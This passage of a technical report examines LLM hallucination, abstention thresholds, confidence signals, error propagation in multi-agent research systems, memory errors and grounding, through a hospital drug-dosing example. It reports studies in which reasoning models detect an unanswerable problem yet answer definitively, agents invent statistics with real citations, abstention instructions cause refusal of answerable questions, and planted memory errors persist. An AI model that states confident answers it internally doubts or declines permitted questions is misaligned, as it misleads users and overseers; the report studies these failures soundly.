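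Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models for the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Moon reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a system that always abstains.

An instruction to abstain can also make a model too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test with older models, in which the instruction eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. An organisation that adds such an instruction should check which questions its agent declines as well as how many.

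### Answering from insufficient documents

Retrieved documents can make a model less likely to abstain, even when they don't contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definitive answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts automatically, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

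They then compared how often models abstained with and without retrieval:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval supplied answers the models lacked. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence. In the hospital, a trial abstract about drug X could make the model more confident in answering a question about dialysis, even if the abstract doesn't cover dialysis.

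An agent that declined whenever its documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context, by drawing on their training, filling gaps between documents or guessing on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict which answers were wrong. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. A hospital might still want its agent to decline any question about doses that its documents can't answer, because a doctor can't verify even a correct dose without a source.

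A context can be sufficient and still wrong, because the definition doesn't require the supported answer to be true. Joren and colleagues defined it this way because a working system has no correct answers to check against. If the hospital's search returned only the superseded protocol, the context would count as sufficient for the answer "10 mg".

### How well models recognise unanswerable questions

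*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions are unanswerable for six kinds of reason: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the information is outdated, the matter is subjective, context is missing, or the intent is unclear. In one example, which resembles the hospital's problem, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight.

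The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

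Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definitive. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports similarly that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. In Kirichenko and colleagues' test, a prompt that described when to abstain led models to decline more of the questions they should have declined, without causing many unnecessary refusals.

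Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and frontier models have improved since. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the rule for t = 0.5, scaled to give a score between −100 and 100. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

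The current results also show how much the ranking depends on the penalty for errors. The published scores imply roughly the following results per 100 questions:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 10 | 37 |
| Share of full answers that were wrong | 24% | 7% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
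| Score at t = 0.9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon and would score higher on a conventional benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher if each error loses 1 point, and far higher if each loses 9.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Gemini 4 Argon, which passed 90% of SlackBench's abstention tasks, has the lowest rate at 4%. But its overall score is outside the top three, which implies it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The test measures what models can recall rather than how well they search, so an agent with access to documents could rank differently.

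### Stated confidence

To decide when an agent should abstain, its operator needs a signal of how likely each answer is to be wrong. The answer's tone doesn't provide that signal. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that hallucinations in medicine have the same confident tone as correct text.

The simplest signal is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. An operator can ask for this estimate along with the answer, or show the answer to the model in a new conversation and ask whether it is true. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated afterwards.

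Operators can correct a badly calibrated signal by checking a sample of answers. If only 80% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right, the system can treat 95% as 80%. But the correction may not carry over to other questions. Moon adjusted confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another. At a threshold of 0.75, this worked less well than just adding the line about "I abstain".

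A model may also fail to act on its own confidence estimate. In Moon's test, the models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. It is therefore safer to have separate software block any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked the same question again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's answers about drug interactions varied when researchers repeated their questions.

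Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates how evenly the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. Counting differently worded answers separately would overstate the disagreement, because a model can express one answer in many ways.

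Suppose the hospital's agent answers the dialysis question five times:

- "Start at 2.5 mg."
- "The starting dose is 2.5 mg."
- "Give 5 mg initially."
- "5 mg is the recommended starting dose."
- "Begin with 1 mg."

The five answers form three groups, with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The sum here is 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.46, or about 1.52 bits. With five answers, entropy can range from 0 bits, when all have the same meaning, to 2.32 bits, when all have different meanings. If the hospital had set its limit at 1 bit, the agent would abstain.

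The extra samples increase cost and delay, and the model can group answers incorrectly. If it grouped "5 mg once a day" with "5 mg twice a day", it would hide a serious disagreement. For a long report, the system has to repeat the process for each important claim, because one dose may vary between samples while most sentences stay the same.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use a sample of checked answers to choose a confidence threshold that keeps errors below a target rate. They can drop individual claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. For a hospital that wants at most 10% of its answers to contain a false claim, the steps could be:

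1. Pharmacists check every claim in the agent's answers to 99 past questions, and the system gives each claim a confidence score.
2. For each answer, the system records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there are none. Dropping every claim at or below that score would leave only true claims.
3. The system sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.72.
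4. In each new answer, the system drops every claim that scores 0.72 or less.

If the new question is like the past ones, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 corresponding scores from the past questions. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th lowest is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the system removes every false claim.

The guarantee depends on the new questions coming from the same mix as the past ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A new drug, a different model or a reorganised archive could violate that condition. The pharmacists' judgements must also be right, and if the hospital adjusts the scoring method after seeing the results, it must check a fresh sample.

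Even when these conditions hold, the 10% is an average over all questions. Answers about dialysis could be wrong much more often if few of the questions concern dialysis. An answer with no claims left also counts as error-free, so the system can meet its target by returning very little. Removing a claim can also change the meaning of the others. If the system keeps "start at 10 mg" but removes "this applies only to normal kidneys", the remaining text is dangerous.

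### The trade-off between coverage and errors

An operator can use any of these signals to set how cautious the agent is. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers the agent gives, but it also lowers coverage (the share of questions it answers) and withholds some correct answers. The invented figures below show this trade-off for 100 questions about doses.

| Answer if confidence exceeds | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld | Score at t = 0.9 |
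|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0 | −140 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 8 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 8% | 21 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 3% | 47 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 prevents four errors but withholds 26 more correct answers. This is worthwhile if an error is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good, but not if it is five times as bad. Someone at the hospital also still has to answer the declined questions. A better signal prevents more errors for each correct answer withheld.

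An error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, the share of prompts the model answers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest error rate per response, at 2.15%, but the highest per package named, at 5.02%. It refused 31.51% of the prompts, and the refusals counted as responses without errors. Excluding the refusals raises the model's error rate per response to about 3.1%.

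### When the model is consistently wrong

The hospital agent's answer, "10 mg, per hospital protocol", passes all of these tests. The superseded protocol clearly lists the dose, so the model could report 97% confidence. Five answers sampled using the same documents could all give 10 mg, for a semantic entropy of 0 bits. In the table above, this answer would be the one remaining error at a threshold of 0.95.

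Alansari and Luqman describe the same weakness in hallucination detection generally. Methods that rely on uncertainty often miss errors the model makes with high confidence, and methods that compare repeated answers do poorly on subtle factual mistakes. Both detect uncertainty about what to write, so they don't catch the error when the agent is certain of the old protocol's contents. Asking a different model may not help if it reads the same file.

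Conformal methods don't solve the problem either. If the pharmacists check the agent's past answers only against the documents it cited, they will mark "10 mg" as true, and the method can't account for the error. If they check against current practice, they will mark it as false despite its confidence score of 0.97. When more than about 10% of the past answers contain such confident errors, the threshold rises so high that the agent says almost nothing. When fewer do, the threshold can stay low, but some wrong doses get through as part of the permitted 10%.

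Repeating the search can expose some of these errors. If each run starts from scratch with different queries, some may rely on the current protocol and answer "5 mg", and the disagreement will raise the entropy. This works only if the agent can find the current protocol and doesn't rely on the old one in every run.

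## How errors pass from one step of an agent to the next

So far the hospital's agent has been a single model that searches, reads and writes. Agents that produce longer reports often divide this work among several models, each of which reads mainly what the previous one wrote. An error in an early summary can then reach the final report with a citation to a real source.

### How several agents assemble a report

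*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems in which a search engine retrieves pages and a component called the searcher shortens them into excerpts or summaries. A researcher agent combines these into notes with citations. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, turns the notes into the final report. Each handover compresses the material and can remove qualifications and citations.

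Suppose a doctor asks for a two-page report on drug X in kidney disease. The trial abstract might pass through the system like this:

1. The searcher writes, "In patients with normal kidneys, 10 mg was a safe starting dose."
2. The researcher writes, "A trial found 10 mg to be a safe starting dose," and cites the trial.
3. The orchestrator writes, "Trial evidence supports starting kidney patients at 10 mg," and keeps the citation.

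The researcher's note left out the restriction to patients with normal kidneys. The orchestrator received only this note, so it could not restore the restriction, and it applied the result to the patients the doctor had asked about.

### A simple estimate and its limits

Suppose a statement passes through five steps, each of which preserves its meaning 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, about 77% of statements (0.95⁵) arrive intact.

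In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a complicated dosing rule is more likely than a simple one to go wrong at each step. The share of statements that arrive intact would be 95% if every step distorted the same 5%, and 75% if each step distorted a different 5%. Clustering can therefore raise the share well above 77%, while other kinds of dependence between errors can lower it only slightly.

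Correcting errors after each step also limits how many accumulate. If checks corrected half of the new errors, 97.5% of statements would stay correct through each step and about 88% through five. Many errors never reach the report because agents discard much of what they collect.

But the estimate follows a fixed set of statements, while a real agent keeps adding new ones. An agent that wrongly accepts 10 mg as the starting dose might use it to calculate a maximum daily dose, then search for side effects at that dose, so one early error affects two later steps. Real steps also differ greatly in quality, so a single figure of 95% can't describe them all.

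### Testing each agent against its own inputs

To find out which agent introduces an error, Hirsch and colleagues test each sentence an agent writes against the material that agent received. The test assumes that this material is correct. A language model, GPT-5 mini, carries it out in four stages:

1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
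2. It sets aside any passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.

Suppose the hospital's orchestrator receives three notes. One gives 5 mg for reduced kidney function and cites the current protocol. Another gives 10 mg for normal kidneys and cites the trial. A third recommends rechecking kidney function after a week but has no citation. The orchestrator could then make all four errors:

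| Error | Sentence in the report | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Double the dose after a month", citing the protocol | No note mentions doubling the dose |
| Uncited input | "Recheck kidney function after a week", citing the protocol | The note with this advice has no citation |
| Uncited output | "Start at 5 mg", with no citation | The note's citation is missing |
| Insufficient citations | "Start at 5 mg, half the trial dose", citing the protocol | The trial's citation is missing |

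In this test, a sentence counts as a hallucination if the agent's inputs don't fully support it, even if it is true. For example, one orchestrator wrote a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safer food. The notes it received didn't support parts of the sentence, although the article it cited discussed some of those points. They may have come from the model's training.

### Which agents make the most mistakes

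Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and William Lugoloobi's TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions. For each of 20 questions, they sampled up to ten sentences per agent. The table shows the percentage of sampled items with any fault, including citation mistakes.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
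|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: excerpts from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher: summary of one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher: summary of several documents | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter, which drafts the chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Summaries of a single document had faults in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries, which cover up to three pages at once. Combining documents probably explains much of this difference, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Tavily, a commercial search service, wrote AI-Q's summaries, while MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano and TrajectoryKit used gpt-oss-20b. The model matters too, since MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit had very different fault rates even though both summarised one page at a time.

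About 56% of the AI-Q researcher's sentences went beyond its inputs, compared with about 10% of the orchestrator's. These hallucinations made up 79% of the faults in the researcher's sentences and 31% of those in the orchestrator's. The orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and the researcher on a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, which may explain the gap. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and hallucinations made up most of the faults at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap the models between roles, so they couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

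To validate the method, graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The automated verdict matched theirs in 76% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa between the two initial judgments of each sentence was 0.71. The method is accurate enough to support the large contrasts in the table, but small differences could be due to misclassification. The students didn't check any sentences from the other two systems.

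### Where the errors in a final report begin

Many faulty sentences never reach the reader. To trace those that do, Hirsch and colleagues started with sentences in the final reports whose citations didn't support them or that lacked a necessary citation. They checked each sentence against the orchestrator's inputs and, if it failed, attributed the error to the orchestrator. If it passed, they checked the passage it was based on against the inputs of the agent that wrote that passage, and continued this way back to the original documents.

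| | Citation recall of final reports | Errors from the orchestrator | Errors from other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% |

AI-Q's orchestrator had a much lower fault rate than its researcher but introduced most of the final errors, partly because it writes the whole report. The tracing method also contributes to this result because it works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a dose and the orchestrator then omits the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

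About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, compared with 11% for MS-Agent and 95% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which are meaningless to a reader. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. For a doctor, an invented dose is far more dangerous than a correct dose without a link to its source, so an overall error rate is a poor measure of safety without this breakdown.

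These results also show that multiplying the accuracy rates of each step can be misleading. In AI-Q, 38% of sentences in the searcher summaries, 29% of the researcher's and 69% of the orchestrator's had no faults, which gives a product of about 8%. Yet in the final reports, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them. The two measures aren't identical, but the orchestrator could also bypass some faulty sentences because it used only part of the material and received source excerpts along with the researcher's notes.

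Other errors passed through every handover. In one AI-Q run, the searcher wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and other partners, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim with citations to real news articles, and the orchestrator included a shorter version in the report. In another run, the researcher invented commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator left out the commands and described the feature in general terms, which made the error harder to spot.

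### Early errors and neglected evidence

Zhan and colleagues used DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks, to trace errors through whole research runs. They divide the errors into four categories: grounding errors (fabrication and misattribution), noise-induced errors (neglected evidence), intent errors (a misread or partly ignored question) and propagation errors, in which the agent bases a later action on an earlier hallucination.

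The tests covered research agents from six companies. The first two columns below are percentages of all claims, including those in intermediate summaries, and the last column is a percentage of planned actions.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Actions based on earlier hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
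| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.9 |

Zhan and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke errors. They ran a pool of questions through two other agents, kept the 75 that produced the most hallucination, and added 25 questions with no valid answer. The rates are therefore useful for comparing types of error but not for estimating how often an agent errs on ordinary questions.

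The low figures in the last column count only planned actions. Zhan and colleagues also looked for links between claims, where an earlier hallucination supported a later one. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the run. These links are only potential, since two false claims can agree without one causing the other. Even so, the pattern suggests that checking early summaries would prevent more errors than checking only the final report.

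The agents also relied heavily on what they found first and made less use of later material, even when it was more relevant. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. If several old hospital documents give a dose of 10 mg and only the current protocol gives 5 mg, an agent could favor 10 mg because it appears more often, regardless of whether it is correct.

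Yu and colleagues found that the most common type of error depends on the system. They ran two open-source research frameworks on 100 tasks each, with GPT-5 as the judge. A run could contain more than one error.

| Runs with each error | Open-deep-research (GPT-5) | Step-deep-research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with weak or no support in the sources | 25 | 80 |
| Drift from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
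| Neglected contradictions or biased choice of sources | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that neglecting a contradiction can lead to unsupported claims later. Their data fit this for only one framework, open-deep-research, where 9 of the 10 runs with neglected contradictions also had unsupported claims, compared with 25% of all runs. In step-deep-research, 18 of the 23 runs with neglected contradictions (78%) also had unsupported claims, which is no more than the overall rate of 80%. The counts are small, and GPT-5 judged the runs of a system that also used GPT-5.

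### Accuracy when an agent combines findings

Statements that connect several sources are often the most useful part of a report, but they may also be the least reliable. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the scientific agent of the same name, made by Edison Scientific. The agent runs for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and analysing a dataset the user supplies. It keeps summaries of the results in a shared record and uses them to write its reports.

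Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers the reports cited. They tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
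| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

There were only 19 synthesis statements, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 36% to 77%. Still, the gap between their accuracy and the 84% accuracy of the other statements is larger than chance would usually produce.

Errors in the underlying findings could explain part of the gap. If each synthesis statement depended on one data finding and one literature finding, and their errors were independent, both findings would be correct about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The observed accuracy was only 58%, which suggests that combining the findings adds more errors, although the sample is too small to confirm this. Mitchener and colleagues think the main cause is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noted that its claims tend to be too strong.

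A typical Kosmos report contains three or four accounts of discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, roughly five claims in each account would be wrong. Every claim links to code or a publication, so a scientist can check it, but Mitchener and colleagues found no reliable automated way to identify the wrong ones.

### When a wrong statement returns as a source

Many agents save what they learn for later tasks, in a private memory or in the organisation's knowledge base. Suppose the hospital's agent saves the note "Drug X, reduced kidney function: start at 10 mg, per hospital protocol." A month later, the hospital deletes the superseded protocol that the dose came from. When another doctor asks about the dose, the agent finds its own note, which is newer than the current protocol, and answers "10 mg" again. A claim check that compares the answer with the note will not catch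 the error.

*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory during simulated dialogues. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

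A stored error can also generate new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which an agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, performs the current task badly and saves the result for future use. The performance of a driving agent with errors in its initial memory fell rapidly within 500 tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a stored error that affects later behaviour and one that the agent writes into new memories. Once an error has spread to new memories, deleting the original record no longer removes it, though the study doesn't treat this spread as inevitable.

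Errors can also pass through the user. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors persisted both because they stayed in memory and because they changed the user's follow-up questions. A doctor who reads "start at 10 mg" might next ask when to increase the dose to 20 mg, and the agent could save that conversation as further evidence that 10 mg is the starting dose.

Memories can mislead an agent even when they are correct. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times without memory. A language model traced 52% of the failures to a lesson saved in memory that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the lesson was wrong. In another 32%, the agent applied a valid lesson to an unsuitable task, misused it, or overlooked a better one.

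### Passing evidence forward and checking handovers

Passing the original passages to the agent that writes the report can limit these errors. In the drug X example, the orchestrator would receive the sentence about patients with normal kidneys along with the researcher's note. Sending every document in full would bring back the problem of long inputs, so the system should send the passage that supports each claim and a link to the full document.

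Each claim should also keep its own citation throughout the process. For the hospital, the researcher could pass on a small record with the claim, the exact supporting passage, the document's title and date, and whether the document is current. If the orchestrator combines two claims, it should keep both records. A list of sources at the end of a note isn't enough, because the next agent would have to guess which source supports which claim.

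Hirsch and colleagues tried both ideas on AI-Q with 50 questions. In one version, they replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the cited pages. In the other, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The figures are percentages, with standard errors.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
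| Excerpts in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without noticeably affecting the overall quality score. The gains are not much larger than the standard errors, so they could be partly due to chance. All three versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would give a more precise estimate. After the instruction, uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation mistakes of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The instruction reduced missing citations more than it improved the match between claims and sources.

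A system can also check statements at each handover, but it needs to compare them with the original evidence. Comparing a statement only with the previous agent's output misses errors already in that output. For example, if the researcher's note says "A trial found 10 mg to be a safe starting dose" but omits that this applies only to patients with normal kidneys, the orchestrator could repeat the sentence and pass the check.

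*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes a system that does this at every stage. The system also compares each output with a summary of the top three documents, in case the first one is wrong. It reportedly detected 89.4% of planted errors within one stage of their entry and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. These figures are weak evidence for real deployments, because Mishra inserted the errors artificially and used only GPT-4o to run the agent. The paper also reports 500 clean runs, but the groups it lists add up to 600.

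Handover checks are most useful before the agent combines findings or saves them. Yu and colleagues recommend that agents retrieve sources, reconcile them and write the report in separate stages, with brief self-checks during the run. The hospital's agent could compare the two protocols and determine which is current before writing. Without that comparison, 10 mg would still pass a handover check.

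Saved statements also need links to their evidence. Lee and colleagues gave an agent access to the original records behind its saved lessons and told it to consult them when a lesson was unclear, conflicted with another or came from a failed task. The agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had only the lessons. It failed 9.7% when rerun without memory, so many failures come from ordinary variation between runs. The tests used simulated household tasks, science experiments and customer service, so the benefit may differ for questions about documents.

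Deleting a wrong memory reduces harm but can leave the agent without information it needs, as *StateWise* (2026) found after changing one record in each of 150 test cases. The hospital should therefore replace "10 mg" with "5 mg" and link the note to the current protocol.

Agent-written notes should also carry a label that distinguishes them from approved documents. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes memory designs that record where each entry came from, so that an agent can give less weight to entries derived from others. Ten notes based on the same old protocol would then count as one source. For doses, the hospital could allow the agent to use its notes only to find approved documents, never as evidence. When the hospital replaces a protocol, it could use the same records to find every saved note that needs correcting.

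## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Grounding means tying an agent's statements to identified sources. It prevents errors before the model writes a draft by controlling what the model reads and how it uses that material. Tests in medicine and law suggest that grounding can remove many errors, but some answers remain wrong even when the system has searched a trusted library and cited a real document.

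### Five design choices

The table sets five common design choices against the six errors. The entries follow from how each error arises and are not measured effects.

| Design choice | Mainly reduces | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Search only approved sources | Data errors | Fabrication, misattribution, distortion, answering without evidence; omissions may increase |
| Select passages before writing | Omission, answering without evidence | Fabrication, misattribution, distortion, data errors |
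| Quote before paraphrasing | Fabrication, distortion, answering without evidence | Misattribution, data errors, omission |
| Attach a source identifier to each statement | Invented references, some misattribution | Other fabrication, distortion, data errors, omission, answering without evidence |
| Query a database for figures | Invented or distorted figures, answering without evidence | Mistakes in the database, omitted caveats, errors in the surrounding text |

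A hospital could limit its agent to approved protocols and the official drug list, which would keep the trial abstract and staff chat out of the working memory. But this restricts only the search, and the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

In the next design, a separate step selects the passages relevant to the question, and the model writes from those alone. This shortens the input, which matters because models often overlook relevant material in the middle of long inputs, an effect Mishra and colleagues call "lost in the middle". However, a short passage can lose its context. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes STARA, a statute search tool that adds the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent section to each provision before a language model judges its relevance. STARA can also filter provisions by keyword to save computing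 time, but the filter sometimes discards valid ones.

A model that quotes before paraphrasing first copies the exact sentences it will use, then writes from them. If it copies "In patients with normal kidneys, 10 mg was a safe starting dose", it is less likely to drop the restriction to patients with normal kidneys. It could still lose that restriction by copying only the second half of the sentence, so the system should require whole sentences. The closest evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who found that citation precision rose when they replaced an agent's notes with source excerpts.

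The software gives every passage a source identifier before the model reads it, and the model must write that identifier after each statement that uses the passage. The software then turns the identifiers into links and rejects any that don't match a passage, so the agent can't cite an imaginary "Renal Dosing Guideline 14". The agent can still attach a real identifier to a statement that the passage doesn't support.

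Figures are less prone to error when they are stored in a database rather than in prose. If a hospital keeps its approved doses in a database, software can look up a dose, such as "5 mg", and insert it directly into the answer, so the model never retypes the number. If no row matches, the lookup returns nothing, whereas a search by meaning usually returns the nearest passages even when none is relevant.

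A model can also write a wrong database query, for example one that retrieves the maximum dose instead of the starting dose. *Semantic Grounding as a Hallucination Mitigation Layer for Reliable AI Agents* (Tuteja, Bisht and Bedi) proposes using small language models to work out what an organisation's tables contain, with a person confirming ambiguous cases.

### A test on 213 prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested grounding by exact lookup at a Chinese teaching hospital. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, checked each of 213 outpatient prescriptions for problems twice, once from its training alone and once with information from the drugs' official package inserts.

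For the second review, software matched the drug codes on the prescription to a database of 583 entries. It then added each drug's indications (the conditions it treats), dosage, contraindications, interactions and precautions to the prompt. Senior pharmacists recorded a hallucination whenever the model contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance.

| Hallucinations about | Without drug information | With drug information |
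|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 16 | 8 |
| Anything else | 26 | 2 |
| Total prescriptions affected | 42 (19.7%) | 10 (4.7%) |

Giving the model drug information halved its errors about interactions and removed almost all its other errors. A dose or an indication appears in one drug's insert, but an interaction involves more than one drug, so the model has to combine information from several inserts. Most of the remaining interaction errors came from prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu, Ding and colleagues suggest that the model may go beyond the supplied text when information about several drugs overlaps.

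Because the model reviewed the same prescriptions both times, the improvement can't be due to one set being easier. Of the 213 prescriptions, 170 had no hallucination in either review and nine had one in both. Another 33 had one only without the drug information, and a single prescription had one only with it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses just the 34 prescriptions whose results differed:

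χ² = (|33 − 1| − 1)² / (33 + 1) ≈ 28.3.

If the drug information made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The comparison had no third review that used search by meaning, so it doesn't show that exact lookup works better than ordinary RAG. It also favours the grounded version, because the pharmacists judged the model largely against the same inserts it had received, and an error in an insert could pass as correct. The database covered every drug in the sample, but in practice the system would send any missing drug to a pharmacist for manual review.

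The 4.7% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 8.4%, and it comes from one model at one hospital. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study measured false warnings about interactions but not missed ones. The pharmacists judged only the problems the model reported, so they would have missed a false statement in its reasons for approving a prescription. The system also had no access to kidney function and couldn't have answered the question about drug X.

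Other clinical evidence also favors retrieval, but it is limited. Heydari and Alavi describe a 150-question urology test in which a system with retrieval gave better answers than the baseline model in 88.5% of cases. A small Llama model with retrieval also outperformed a much larger one without it.

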